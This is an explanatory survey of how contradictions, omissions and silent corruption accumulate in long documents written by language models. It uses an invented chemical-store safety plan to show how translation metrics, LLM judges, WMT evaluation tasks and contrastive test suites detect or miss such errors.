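# Detecting silent fidelity decay in long documents produced by language models

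## What fidelity decay is and why it goes unnoticed

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write and revise documents that run to dozens of pages. Each page tends to read well on its own, but it may not agree with the other pages, the model's instructions or its source material. Fidelity decay is the build-up of these errors as a document grows longer or is edited repeatedly. It matters most in safety auditing, the checking of documents and records on which decisions about preventing serious harm depend. An auditor who checks a plan one page at a time can approve every page without noticing that the plan as a whole is unsafe to follow.

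*Fidelity* is a text's agreement with its source, its instructions or its own earlier statements. This three-part division comes from research on hallucination, the usual word for model output that looks credible but is wrong. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) separates factuality, which is agreement with the world, from faithfulness, which fails when the output conflicts with the user's directions, the supplied context or another part of the output. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a project that trained models to detect hallucinations, divides them into eleven types, seven of which are failures of faithfulness.

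A document can be faithful without being true. A plan that copies a wrong figure from a manufacturer's data sheet and repeats it on every page has no fidelity error. If a writer gives the wrong figure early and the right one later, the later sentence is true but introduces a fidelity error. A checker can therefore compare texts without knowing any chemistry or engineering, but the comparison only shows that two figures conflict, not which one is correct.

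Fidelity decay has no settled name. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes "consistency errors" in long fiction. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) found that errors "silently corrupt documents" over long series of edits. Microsoft's follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, calls this "fidelity degradation" and cautions that verification steps in deployed products can reduce it. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) covers the loss of instruction-following within a single long output. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), the similar term "sequence fidelity" refers to a property of the model rather than of any one document, namely the probability that a whole output falls within a set tolerance of a reference answer.

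Decay can mean that errors become more frequent as a document goes on, or only that they accumulate at a steady rate. Even at a steady rate, the total rises with length, and Li and colleagues observed a roughly linear rise. In *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), when the target length doubled from 3,000 to 6,000 words, the number of errors per 10,000 words fell from 1.39 to 0.48 for one model and rose from 0.47 to 1.20 for another, though with only twenty stories per length. There is still reason to expect one error to lead to others. A model generates each piece of text from what came before, so everything after a mistake rests on what *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* calls "a corrupted prefix". Later pages may then be consistent with the mistake, and a wrong figure repeated on five pages looks better supported than a correct one that appears once.

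### A safety plan with three errors

In an invented example, a company asks a language model for a safety plan for a chemical store, and the model produces 60 tidy pages. The pressure limit for one tank is 80 bar on page 3 but 85 bar on page 41. According to section 2, every tank will undergo a leak test, but the later tank-by-tank descriptions of those tests leave out tank 7. The company's instructions ruled out night work, but a shift on page 52 starts at 23:00.

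The pressure limit is an *entity attribute*, a property that the text gives to a person, object or quantity. The leak test is a *commitment*, a promise to do or supply something later in the document. The ban on night work is a *stated constraint*, a rule that the instructions, or the document itself, impose on the rest of the text. To find the pressure limit error, a checker has to compare two pages of the plan. To find the leak test error, they have to compare one sentence with the whole rest of the plan. To find the night shift error, they have to compare page 52 with a set of instructions that may not be in the plan. If the instructions aren't there, a reader who has only the 60 pages cannot find the error.

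They also differ in form. A contradiction exists when two statements cannot both hold, as with 80 and 85 bar. The 23:00 shift is also a contradiction, but one of the conflicting statements is in the instructions. An omission is the absence of something the text had to contain. Xu and colleagues count an absence as an error only where the task calls for a complete account. Tank 7's missing test is an omission because of the promise in section 2.

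Corruption is content that is still present but has become wrong, measured against a source or an earlier version. Laban and colleagues separate it from deletion by counting a document's elements (the ingredients in a recipe, say) before and after an edit and its reversal. They attribute any fall in the count to deletion and the rest of the loss to corruption. Corruption can create a contradiction, but either can occur without the other. Suppose the plan originally had 80 bar on both pages, and the model, asked to reformat the tank tables, returned page 41 with 85. The two pages would then contradict each other, and a search inside the plan could find the error. If the model had changed both pages to 85, the plan would be consistent, and only someone who had kept the old version or the data sheet could detect the error.

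### Why each page looks fine

Someone who opens the plan at page 41 sees a plausible limit for a tank, and nothing on page 3 looks odd either. The error is a *silent inconsistency*, which no single passage reveals because each is fluent and plausible alone. To find it, a reader has to remember a number for 38 pages without knowing in advance which of the hundreds in the plan matters. The plan's 60 pages form 1,770 pairs, and any pair might conflict.

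Research on children's reading suggests the same. *Children's comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative* explains that readers miss an inconsistency when they no longer have the contradicted information available in memory. According to *Online inference making and comprehension monitoring in children during reading*, inconsistencies are harder to notice when the conflicting pieces of information are not adjacent. Adults reading a technical plan probably behave similarly, but this is a guess.

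Whether fidelity decay is silent depends on the reader as much as the text. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) criticizes error taxonomies in general for classifying the output without considering whether the person using it will notice the error. They give the same label to a contradiction between adjacent sentences and one between passages 38 pages apart. An engineer will probably query the first, but may set a relief valve without noticing the second.

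The missing leak test is harder to record. Annotators normally mark an *error span*, the stretch of text that is wrong, but here no such stretch exists. The promise in section 2 is fine as written, and so is the description of each test in the plan. An annotator could mark the promise, but the error is the missing test. As Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, "an omission leaves no text to point at". They tested LLM judges, which are language models asked to score a text or look for errors in it, on pairs of clinical notes, each with one sound note and one copy containing a single flaw. Across eight judge designs, the flawed note got the lower score in 79 to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but in 50 to 63% when it was a missing fact. Chance would give 50%.

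Models have trouble noticing deletions even when they have the original text to compare against. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models both versions of a document and asked which lines were missing. Three models that could spot inserted lines almost perfectly in poetry did far worse on deleted ones, with an average drop of 56.9% over poetry and code. Putting a placeholder at each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average. This fits the paper's explanation that a model's attention mechanism works by matching against pieces of text, and a gap contains no text to match. The models and scores are now old, but Fox and colleagues found the same asymmetry a year later in a harder setting, where no complete note was available for comparison.

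Whether people share this blindness is less clear. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, suggests that omissions may be especially hard for reviewers to catch, because they must recognise what is absent. But Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. Perhaps physicians already know what a note should contain. A reader of the safety plan would have to think of making a list of tanks to check against.

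### Why translators met the problem first

Machine translation systems of the 2010s mostly translated one sentence at a time, and evaluators scored their output one *segment* (usually a sentence or paragraph) at a time. This method missed sentences that were good translations on their own but wrong in their document, a flaw that became noticeable once systems translated single sentences well. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to compare human and machine translations of Chinese news. When the raters saw isolated sentences, they had no significant preference on meaning, and the human version won 86 of the 189 comparisons that did not end in a tie. When they saw whole documents, it won 104 of 178, a significant majority. In one six-sentence article, the machine translated a single app's name as "Twitter Move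 Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context*, examined 2,000 pairs of consecutive subtitle sentences that a system had translated from English into Russian. They found that 211 pairs contained at least one bad sentence, and another 140 consisted of two good sentences that did not fit together. Sentence-by-sentence grading would therefore have missed about 40% of the faulty pairs.

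### Precision, recall and agreement

Two numbers describe how well a human or automated detector works. *Precision* is the share of reported errors that are real. *Recall* is the share of real errors that the detector reports. Suppose a program checks the safety plan and reports four problems: the pressure clash, the night shift and two harmless differences of wording. Two of the four are real errors, so its precision is 1/2. It found two of the three errors in the plan, so its recall is 2/3. Researchers often combine precision (P) and recall (R) into one score, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.57 here. F1 doesn't show whether a detector tends to miss errors or raise false alarms, and for a chemical store, failing to report the missing leak test is much more serious than raising two false alarms.

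Researchers can estimate a checker's precision by reviewing each error it reports, but measuring recall requires a full list of the errors, which nobody has for a real document. One solution is to insert known errors, called *planted errors*. In *Lost in Stories*, Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted inconsistencies. Their automated checker found 550 of them, a recall of 0.55, with a precision of 0.884, or about 620 reports in total. Two professional web novelists found 171. They earned a dollar a story and finished all 200 within two days, so their 17.1% recall may reflect haste as much as any limit of human attention. The answer key also listed only the planted errors, so a report of a genuine contradiction that the model had introduced by accident would have counted as a false positive.

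Unless errors are planted in a text, measured recall depends on whose list of errors is treated as complete. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled translators marked 90% of the errors that annotators for WMT, the yearly machine translation conference, had marked in the same material. The WMT annotators had marked only 21% of the errors that the translators marked.

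Raw percentages overstate agreement between annotators, since two people who mark almost nothing will agree almost everywhere. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this: α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>, where D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance gives 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative value. By convention, even tentative conclusions require at least 0.667. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, found that human annotators of long translated passages scored well below that on most data, but doubted that the threshold is realistic for such fine-grained work. They also compared the marked spans by F1, treating one annotator's marks as the answer key for another's. The human score was 0.37 for mistranslation and 0.08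 for inconsistency. Rare categories generally score low, which accounts for some of the gap, but on these figures one annotator's list of inconsistencies does not predict well what the next will find. Even high agreement would not show that annotators had caught every error, because two readers who both miss tank 7 still agree with each other.

Evaluators also have to choose what to compare a text with. *Reference-based* evaluation compares it with a reference written by a person. BLEU, the best-known translation metric, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one, so it penalises correct translations that use different words. The reference may also contain errors. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written reference notes against transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of 10.7 per note in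 one collection and 7.1 in the other. *Reference-free* evaluation checks the text against its source, its instructions or itself. This is almost the only option for the safety plan, because a second plan by a human engineer would differ from the first in many legitimate ways, and a comparison of wording would make the discrepancy between 80 and 85 bar hard to find among them. Edited documents are easier to check against a reference, because the version from before the edit can serve as one.

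## Document-level translation metrics

A *document-level metric* is an automatic score that draws on context beyond one segment. Some machine translation researchers give an existing metric more text at a time, some match up the sentences of two long texts before scoring them, and others count features that depend on context, such as pronouns and technical terms.

Nearly all of these metrics compare a translation with its source or with a human translation, so an evaluator cannot apply them directly to a plan that a model wrote from instructions. Suppose instead that engineers wrote the chemical store's safety plan in German and a model translated it into English. The German text gives the tank's limit as 80 bar throughout and describes a leak test for tank 7, but the English text gives 85 bar on page 41 and omits the test. In both texts, the shift on page 52 starts at 23:00 because the engineers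 forgot the company's ban on night work. A metric that compares the two texts might detect the wrong limit and the missing test, but it cannot detect the night shift error because the model translated that passage correctly.

### Giving an existing metric more text

BLEU normally matches sequences of up to four words, one sentence at a time. d-BLEU treats the whole document as one long sentence and counts matches anywhere in it. This helps when a model has merged or split sentences, but it ignores where each match occurs. If a translation swapped the pressure limits of two tanks, every "80 bar" and "85 bar" would still match, and only the longer sequences containing them would lower the score. In a 20,000-word translation otherwise identical to its reference, one wrong number prevents at most ten word sequences from matching and lowers d-BLEU from 100 to about 99.99.

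Researchers still use d-BLEU as a main measure, even for systems designed to improve consistency. *GRAFT* (Dutta, Manchanda and colleagues, 2025) describes a translator that identifies which passages depend on each other, then reuses names, pronouns and phrases from its earlier translations in the later passages that need them. It scored an average of 2.8 d-BLEU points higher than strong baselines on a set of TED talks. More word sequences therefore matched the references, but d-BLEU alone cannot show how much of the gain came from more consistent names and how much from better sentences.

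COMET scores translations with a neural network trained on human ratings, rather than by matching words. In 2022, Vernikos and colleagues extended it into doc-COMET, which puts the two preceding sentences in front of the one being scored. The network can use them to interpret a pronoun or an ambiguous word, but it scores only the current sentence. In the version that uses a reference, the preceding sentences for the translation also come from the reference, so that earlier mistakes in the translation don't distort the score. As a result, the network never receives two passages of the same translation together and cannot detect a conflict between them.

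SLIDE (Raunak and colleagues, 2024) moves a window of several sentences along the source and the translation and scores each window without a reference translation. Each window contains neighbouring sentences, so a name that changes from one sentence to the next could lower the score. However, Wang, Ding and colleagues point out in *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025) that SLIDE only suits systems that translate sentence by sentence, because the windows in the two languages have to line up.

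No such window is long enough to include both page 3 and page 41. COMET accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) per input, or about a page. MetricX, a similar network, accepts 1,536 tokens for all its inputs together. A higher limit would not be enough either. Wang and colleagues joined sentences into longer passages that fitted within MetricX's limit, then deleted one or two sentences from the translations, and the scores showed little sensitivity to the deletions. These metrics might still catch the 85 bar on page 41, but only by comparing that sentence with its German original, which an ordinary sentence-level metric also does.

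### Matching sentences before scoring them

Wang and colleagues' own method, SEGALE, keeps the metric unchanged but changes how the text is prepared for it. A program splits the source and the translation into sentences and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then pairs runs of source sentences with runs of translated ones, in order, so that the total penalty for poor matches and unpaired sentences is as low as possible. Each unpaired sentence adds a fixed penalty. If this penalty is too high, the program pairs unrelated sentences and hides an omission, but if it is too low, the program leaves good translations unpaired. SEGALE starts with a high penalty and lowers it in small steps until the share of unpaired sentences jumps or the penalties for the matches become suspiciously low, then goes back one step.

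COMET or MetricX then scores each pair. An unpaired sentence gets the worst possible score, and the document's score is the average of all these scores. SEGALE also reports the ratio of unpaired sentences to aligned pairs, as a sign of omissions and additions.

To test this ratio, Wang and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the sentences from translations in three language pairs. The ratio rose from 0.7% to 5.8%, so the method underestimates omissions by about two fifths, perhaps because the program can pair a missing sentence's neighbour with a longer stretch of source text. When they instead deleted 10% of the source sentences, so that the translation had too much text, the ratio was 11.2%. The document scores were more reliable. With the deletions in place, COMET's correlation with human judgments was 0.349 under SEGALE, compared with 0.352 with the true pairings and 0.218 with mwerSegmenter,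 an older tool for the same job.

For a plan of 400 sentences, a ratio of 0.7% means about three false alarms, so a plan missing one sentence would have nearly the same ratio as a complete one. The list of unpaired sentences is more useful, because an auditor can read four German sentences in a minute and notice that one describes tank 7's leak test. But if the German engineers had forgotten that test themselves, it would be missing from both versions and the list would not reveal the omission. The procedure should also work on two English versions of a plan, before and after an edit, though Wang and colleagues tested only translations.

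Omissions are common enough to be worth detecting. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, found omissions or additions in 21.2% of 5,000 real-world translations by the team's previous model, and the new model reduced that share by 74%. These errors also become more frequent as documents get longer, which is decay in the stricter sense of a rising error rate. When Wang and colleagues ran SEGALE on whole books, omissions and additions rose sharply in many open-weight models as the input grew, well before it reached the length the developers advertised.

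### Counting pronouns, names and terms

Other metrics score only the words that a translator cannot choose correctly from one sentence. BlonDe, from Jiang and colleagues (2022), marks names, verb tenses, pronouns and linking words such as "however" in an English translation and its reference, and calculates an F1 score from the counts. The MuDA taggers, from Fernandes and colleagues (2023), mark words that depend on context, including pronouns, polite forms and repeated vocabulary, and measure how well a translation reproduces them. Zero-pronoun accuracy is the share of missing pronouns that a translation restores correctly, and is used for languages such as Chinese and Japanese, in which speakers often leave pronouns out. A Chinese instruction might read "must leave the room before filling starts", and an English translator has to work out from earlier sentences who must leave. A mistake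 there could matter a great deal, but none of these metrics tracks a pressure limit or a promise through a document.

Terminology consistency, or cTT, comes closer. Suppose a term occurs k times in the source. An evaluator lists its k translations, compares every pair and calculates

consistency = number of matching pairs ÷ [k(k − 1)/2]

A repeated term's score is the fraction of pairs of its translations that match, and a document's cTT is the average of these scores. If the German word for a relief valve occurs ten times and the model writes "relief valve" seven times and "safety valve" three times, 21 pairs match on "relief valve" and 3 on "safety valve". So 24 of the 45 pairs match, and the term scores 0.53.

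The ratio measures consistency, not correctness. Ten identical wrong translations score 1, so optimising a model for cTT might only teach it to repeat its mistakes. cTT would also lower the score for changes of wording that are often legitimate, such as introducing "machine translation" and then switching to "MT".

*TermJudge* (2026) judges each occurrence of a term instead of counting. It takes the expected translation from a glossary or, if the glossary has none, from the model's own most frequent choice, once an LLM judge has checked that choice. Occurrences that match pass automatically. For a mismatch, the judge first decides whether the translation is wrong. If it isn't, the judge uses a second prompt to decide whether the context justifies the variation, for example to introduce an abbreviation or avoid repetition. The second prompt also covers the reverse problem, two distinct source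 terms given the same translation. On biomedical texts scored by human experts, TermJudge agreed with the experts better than ten alternative metrics did. It would still approve both pages of the safety plan, because the term "pressure limit" is correct on each and TermJudge doesn't check the number beside it.

The table lists what an evaluator has to supply for each method and whether it could find the two translation errors.

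| Method | What it needs | 85 bar on page 41 | Missing test for tank 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-BLEU | Human reference | Negligible effect on the score | Small effect on the score |
| doc-COMET | Source, paired sentences and usually a reference | Possibly, from that sentence alone | Only if someone has already paired the sentences |
| SLIDE | Source and paired sentences | Possibly, from that sentence alone | Only if someone has already paired the sentences |
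| SEGALE | Source, sentence splitter and multilingual embedding model | Possibly, from that sentence alone | Often, as an unpaired sentence |
| BlonDe, MuDA | Human reference and taggers for the language | No | At most a small effect on the counts |
| Zero-pronoun accuracy | Source with its missing pronouns marked | No | No |
| cTT | Source, list of terms and word alignment | Only if the evaluator treats the value as a term | No |
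| TermJudge | Source, glossary and LLM judge | No | No |

### How an average hides one serious error

An evaluator could adapt cTT to the pressure limit by treating each stated value as a translation of the same term. Suppose the plan mentions the limit 20 times, giving it as 80 bar 19 times and 85 bar once. Of the 190 pairs of mentions, 171 match, so the score is 0.90. In general, one wrong mention among k gives a score of 1 − 2/k, so the score rises each time the plan repeats the correct figure, even if the wrong one is in the instructions for setting the relief valve. The score would also be 0.90 if 19 mentions were wrong and one was right. If the score is averaged over 50 quantities and the other 49 are perfectly consistent, it rises to 0.998.

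A mean over segments has the same weakness. Suppose a metric scores each of the plan's 400 segments from 0 to 1. In one translation, every segment gets 0.90 except the one with the wrong pressure limit, which gets 0, so the mean is 0.898. A second translation has the correct limit, but clumsy phrasing lowers the scores of 100 segments from 0.90 to 0.85, so its mean is 0.888. The translation with the wrong limit therefore scores higher. That ranking is reasonable for finding out which system usually translates better, since one sentence in 400 is little evidence of that, but it is no use to someone who has to decide whether to follow this particular plan.

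*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes a program that prompts a language model separately to check accuracy against the source, fluency within each segment, and consistency across the whole document. For the consistency check, the model lists recurring names, terms and fixed expressions, decides which variant doesn't fit the rest of the document, and marks it wherever it occurs. Adding this check changed 2,726 of 26,885 segment scores (10.1%) but did not change the ranking of the translation systems.

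Dilution is only part of the explanation. Kim and colleagues note that consistency errors are rare compared with other errors, but also that their model struggled to track recurring items over a long document and found fewer errors than they had hoped. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and a current one might find more. The competing systems may also have been about equally inconsistent, in which case even a perfect check would not have changed the ranking.

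*Beyond Prompts* (2026) warns that averaging results by segment gives a segment with one error the same weight as a segment with many, and can overstate the performance of evaluators with low recall. For example, if three segments contain one, one and eight errors, a detector that finds only the two single errors has an average recall of 0.67, even though it has found two of the ten errors. *Beyond Prompts* therefore reports recall on severe errors separately, which is much closer to what a safety auditor needs.

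### What the WMT evaluation tasks found

WMT holds a yearly competition for evaluation methods. Its organisers compare the entries with human judgments at the *system level* (ranking translation systems) and the *segment level* (scoring individual passages). *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models did well at the system level, but older metrics with access to a reference translation beat them at the segment level.

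Locating errors was much harder than scoring translations. According to Almaghout and colleagues, the best automatic detectors of 2025 reached an F1 of only 9 to 13%, while human annotators reached 47%. The organisers calculate this F1 over individual characters, so a detector that marks a whole clause where the annotator marked one word loses points even though it found the error. The F1 is therefore not the share of errors found. Even so, the results show that a program can rank translation systems well and still be poor at locating a specific error, such as a wrong number in a long document.

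For the 2026 edition, WMT asked for evaluators that judge quality in the context of a document or a long passage, though they still score single segments. It also added a task in which evaluators pick out error-free segments, which could be published "without further human intervention". This is close to an auditor signing off a page. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, developed their entry using a definition similar to the official one. It counts a segment as error-free if human annotators score it at least 85 out of 100 and mark no error in it. If the source contradicts itself, faithful translations of both contradictory statements could meet that definition. Document context made little difference to Kim and colleagues' entry, whose consistency check changed the error-free label of only 0.7% of segments.

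LLM judges overtook conventional metrics at scoring translations in 2026. *Hy-MT3* reprints the results for eight language pairs. The overall score averages agreement with human judgments at the two levels. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 0.830 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.828, both without a reference translation. chrF, which counts shared character sequences, reached 0.746, and the 2022 version of COMET reached 0.736. Most of the difference was at the segment level, where Gemini scored 0.736 and COMET 0.610. The LLM judges' lead reverses the 2025 result, but WMT changed its human annotation method between the two years, so better models may not be the only reason.

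The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the organisers' findings paper with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". If they are, a company could run a good evaluator on its own computers without sending a confidential safety plan to an outside provider.

LLM judges also score more consistently than people, but consistency does not guarantee accuracy. Tencent's team had ten annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English, and ran its own LLM-based evaluator, TransRubric, ten times on each. The standard deviation of the ten scores averaged 15.6 points out of 100 for the annotators and 3.3 for TransRubric. Yet when the team compared pairs of translations of the same text, TransRubric agreed with the expert verdict on which was better only 59.9% of the time, compared with an average of 54.7% for the annotators.

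### Expert documents and written checklists

Most of this evidence comes from short texts. *DiscoX* (2025) tests Chinese–English translation on 200 expert texts, including scientific papers, that average 1,712 tokens, or three to four pages. Specialists wrote a checklist for each text. One item, for a literary text, requires the translator to translate a word for "garden" as "Ditan Park" or "the park", because the word refers to that park in context.

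The accompanying evaluator, Metric-S, uses several LLM judges. One rejects outputs that are not translations, such as summaries. Others look for errors in accuracy, fluency and appropriateness, and the accuracy check includes the checklist. A further step traces related errors to a common cause and keeps only one of them, so that a single mistake isn't penalized twice. On 50 sampled texts, Metric-S agreed with human experts about which of two translations was better in 70.3% of comparisons, averaged over the system and segment levels. XCOMET-QE, a neural metric that also works without a reference translation, agreed with them in 34.7%. Metric-S matched the experts much more often when ranking systems (80% and 90% in the two translation directions) than when ranking translations of individual segments (55% and 56%).

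Metric-S also avoids the dilution problem, because it subtracts points for each error instead of averaging. A minor error costs 2 points out of 100, a major one 5, a critical one 10 and an extremely critical one 50. A wrong pressure limit could therefore halve the score of a plan of any length. But small errors add up in a long document. Thirty minor accuracy errors would use up all 60 points for accuracy, and a 60-page plan could easily contain that many.

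The checklists may be the most useful part for safety documents. An engineer could write that the tank's limit must be 80 bar wherever it appears, that every tank needs a leak test and that no shift may start at night. A judge with that list might find all three errors, including the night shift, which no comparison with the German text can reveal. But someone has to know in advance what to put on the list, and that takes time. DiscoX took 1,330 person-hours to create, or nearly seven hours for each text in the final set.

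## Contrastive test suites

An average score over a whole document can hide one wrong detail. Evaluators can avoid this by testing one detail at a time with a contrastive test suite, which is a collection of *contrastive pairs*. Each pair consists of a text that is correct in its context and a copy with a single change that makes it wrong there. A model scores both texts, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the correct text gets the higher score.

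Translation researchers usually take the score from the model's own probabilities. A translation model writes by estimating how probable each possible next word is, given the source and the words so far. An evaluator can instead feed it a finished translation Y of a source X and read off the probability of each of the n words. The score is the average logarithm of these probabilities:

score(Y | X) = (1/n) × [log p(y<sub>1</sub> | X) + log p(y<sub>2</sub> | X, y<sub>1</sub>) + … + log p(y<sub>n</sub> | X, y<sub>1</sub> … y<sub>n−1</sub>)]

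The closer the score is to 0, the more probable the translation. The model only ranks texts that the evaluator supplies, so no human has to judge the result, and the model cannot lose points for unusual wording as it can under BLEU.

### Balanced pairs and models that ignore context

Bawden, Sennrich and colleagues wrote two English–French suites of 200 pairs each for *Evaluating Discourse Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation* (2017). In one item, a speaker complains about flies and someone offers to kill "it". The French pronoun must agree with the noun in the previous French sentence, so it is *la* if the noun is feminine and *le* if it is masculine. The item has four versions, which translate "flies" as *mouches* (feminine), *moucherons* (masculine), *araignées* (feminine) or *papillons* (masculine). *Araignées* and *papillons* mean spiders and butterflies, but the pronoun still has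 to agree with them.

All four versions end with the same choice between *la* and *le*. If a model doesn't use the previous sentence, its score for each pronoun is the same in all four versions, so it picks the same pronoun each time and is right in exactly two. Its accuracy is 50% even if it scores one pronoun much higher than the other. The sentence-by-sentence model in the experiment got 80% of the masculine singular items right and 20% of the feminine singular ones, an average of 50%. The best model reached 72.5%. On the other suite, which tests word choice and repetition, the best accuracy was 57%.

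*A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (Müller, Rios and colleagues, 2018) introduced ContraPro, a much larger suite built automatically from film subtitles. It has 12,000 English sentences containing "it", each with a correct German translation and two copies of that translation with the wrong pronoun. *Er*, *sie* and *es* are each correct in 4,000 items, so a model that always chose the same pronoun would score 33%. Two models that translated one sentence at a time scored 44% and 47%, and the best model with context scored 60%.

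A model without context can score above 33%, because including equal numbers of each answer only removes the advantage of always choosing the same one. In 2,400 items, the noun is in the same sentence as the pronoun, and in others the wording may hint at the answer. In *Divide and Rule* (Lupo, Dinarelli and Besacier, 2021), a model without context scored 79.5% on a French suite built the same way, where random guessing would score 50% because each item has two options. Bawden and colleagues' design makes such hints useless by pairing the same final sentence with contexts that require different answers.

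ContraPro has another flaw that matters for any test of distance. The correct answer is *es* in 27% of items when the noun is one sentence back, but in 75% when it is more than three sentences back. One model without context tended to choose *es* when it had no better evidence, so it scored 38% on the first group and 67% on the second, although its input never included the sentence containing the noun.

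Voita and colleagues chose which error types to test by counting how often each occurred. Of the 140 pairs of Russian subtitle sentences that were good separately but not together, 37% had errors of deixis (words such as "you" and "here", whose meaning depends on the situation), 29% of ellipsis (words that English omits but Russian needs) and 14% of lexical cohesion (such as two Russian versions of one name). Their suite has 3,000 items on deixis, 2,000 on lexical cohesion and 1,000 on ellipsis. The deixis items test whether a translation keeps to the formal or the informal "you". Each passage comes in an all-formal and an all-informal version, and the faulty copies switch the last sentence to the other form. Each form is right equally often, so a model without context again scores 50%.

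The deixis items are also split evenly across three distances, measured by how many sentences back the nearest relevant context is. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly at each distance.

| Model | 1 back | 2 back | 3 back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| One previous sentence | 83.0 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Three previous sentences | 88.8 | 85.6 | 76.4 |
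| DocRepair | 94.8 | 93.1 | 87.7 |

The model that sees only one previous sentence drops to chance accuracy when the evidence lies further back. DocRepair, from *Context-Aware Monolingual Repair for Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019), corrects groups of four translated sentences without seeing the English source, so it has to rely on whether the sentences agree with each other.

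Accuracy on these suites rose quickly. *A Comparison of Approaches to Document-level Machine Translation* (Ma, Edunov and Auli, 2021) reports that models without context scored about 50% on ContraPro and averaged 44% on the four parts of the Russian suite, while the best models with context scored 81% and 87%. BLEU scores changed little with this kind of progress. In one of Lupo and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on Russian ellipsis rose from 25% to 60% while BLEU stayed at about 31. But the Russian items are only four sentences long, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can connect page 3 of a plan with page 41.

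### Scoring a text and writing one

A model may rank two given translations correctly but write something else when it translates, as Müller and colleagues acknowledged. In *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation*, Post and Junczys-Dowmunt (2023) found that many models did extremely well on contrastive suites but failed to produce the right pronoun in their own translations.

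Contrastive tests can also overstate how often a model makes an error. *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2021) tested English–German models for two errors that such models almost never make. These were replacing a noun with *Ding* ("thing") and using the genitive after prepositions that require the dative, a mistake people make when trying to sound correct. On pairs made from human translations, small models trained to imitate larger ones got only 91.2% of the genitive items right, which suggests an error in about one case in eleven. The same models got 99.6% right on pairs made from machine translations.

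One item shows the cause. The English sentence is a question about why Judah lost its land and temple, and the human translator used the uncommon preposition *mitsamt* ("along with"). The model scored the correct version at −2.58 and the faulty one slightly higher, at −2.55, so it failed the item. It scored its own translation, which used a plain "and", at −0.11. The test had compared two sentences that the model would hardly ever write. Vamvas and Sennrich therefore recommend building pairs from machine-written text when the aim is to predict what a model will write.

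Even on machine-written pairs, models still preferred a translation with a missing clause about one time in eight. The scoring formula may be partly responsible, because the score is an average per word and deleting a clause that is hard to predict can raise it. A probability score is therefore probably not a reliable way to detect an omission like tank 7's missing leak test.

Another difficulty is that many leading commercial models return text but not the probability of a text that the user supplies, so evaluators cannot calculate the score. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt's solution to the gap between scoring and writing also works for these models. They have the model translate the passage, then count the item as correct if the output contains the right word and none of the wrong ones. This can penalise a good translation that avoids the word.

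*Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production* (Wicks and Post, 2023) describes CTXPRO, a tool that finds suitable items in existing translations between English and seven other languages. It covers gender, formality, the difference between "it" and "she" or "he", and two kinds of ellipsis. To find a gender item in German, for example, it looks for an "it" translated as *sie*, traces "it" back to an English noun and checks that the matching German noun is feminine. Formality rarely depends on one identifiable word, so CTXPRO does not look for one. For this reason, *You Are What You Train* (2025), which uses the CTXPRO data, gives distances for every type of item except formality.

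Tests of written output have their own weakness, because their scores depend on how the output is selected as well as on what the model can produce. *Unlocking Latent Discourse Translation in LLMs Through Quality-Aware Decoding* (Mohammed, Niculae and Zerva, 2025) used F1 to compare the context-dependent words in language models' English to Brazilian Portuguese translations with those in a human translation. TowerInstruct, a model specialised for translation, scored 66 on formality and 50 on pronouns when it was given the five previous sentences and wrote the most probable word at each step. The scores rose to 76 and 60 when 50 translations were sampled instead and the one most similar to the rest was kept. The model could therefore make better choices than it did by default, although this method also improved its translations in general.

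NLLB, an older model that translated one sentence at a time, scored 75 on formality, well above TowerInstruct's default. Without context, it was guessing, and its guesses often matched the human translator's choice. On a balanced suite such as Voita and colleagues', it would have scored 50%.

WMT's test suites also use written output. Evaluators submit source texts, receive every competing system's translations and score them however they like. The rules for WMT26 (2026) explicitly allow evaluators to use language models to create and score suites.

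### Rare errors in ordinary text

A contrastive test suite concentrates cases that may be rare in other text. When Wicks and Post searched film subtitles, gender items and one type of ellipsis together made up only 0.2 to 0.8% of lines, depending on the language, while formality items made up about 17% of lines for German. A model's overall accuracy on a suite therefore depends heavily on how many items of each type the evaluator includes.

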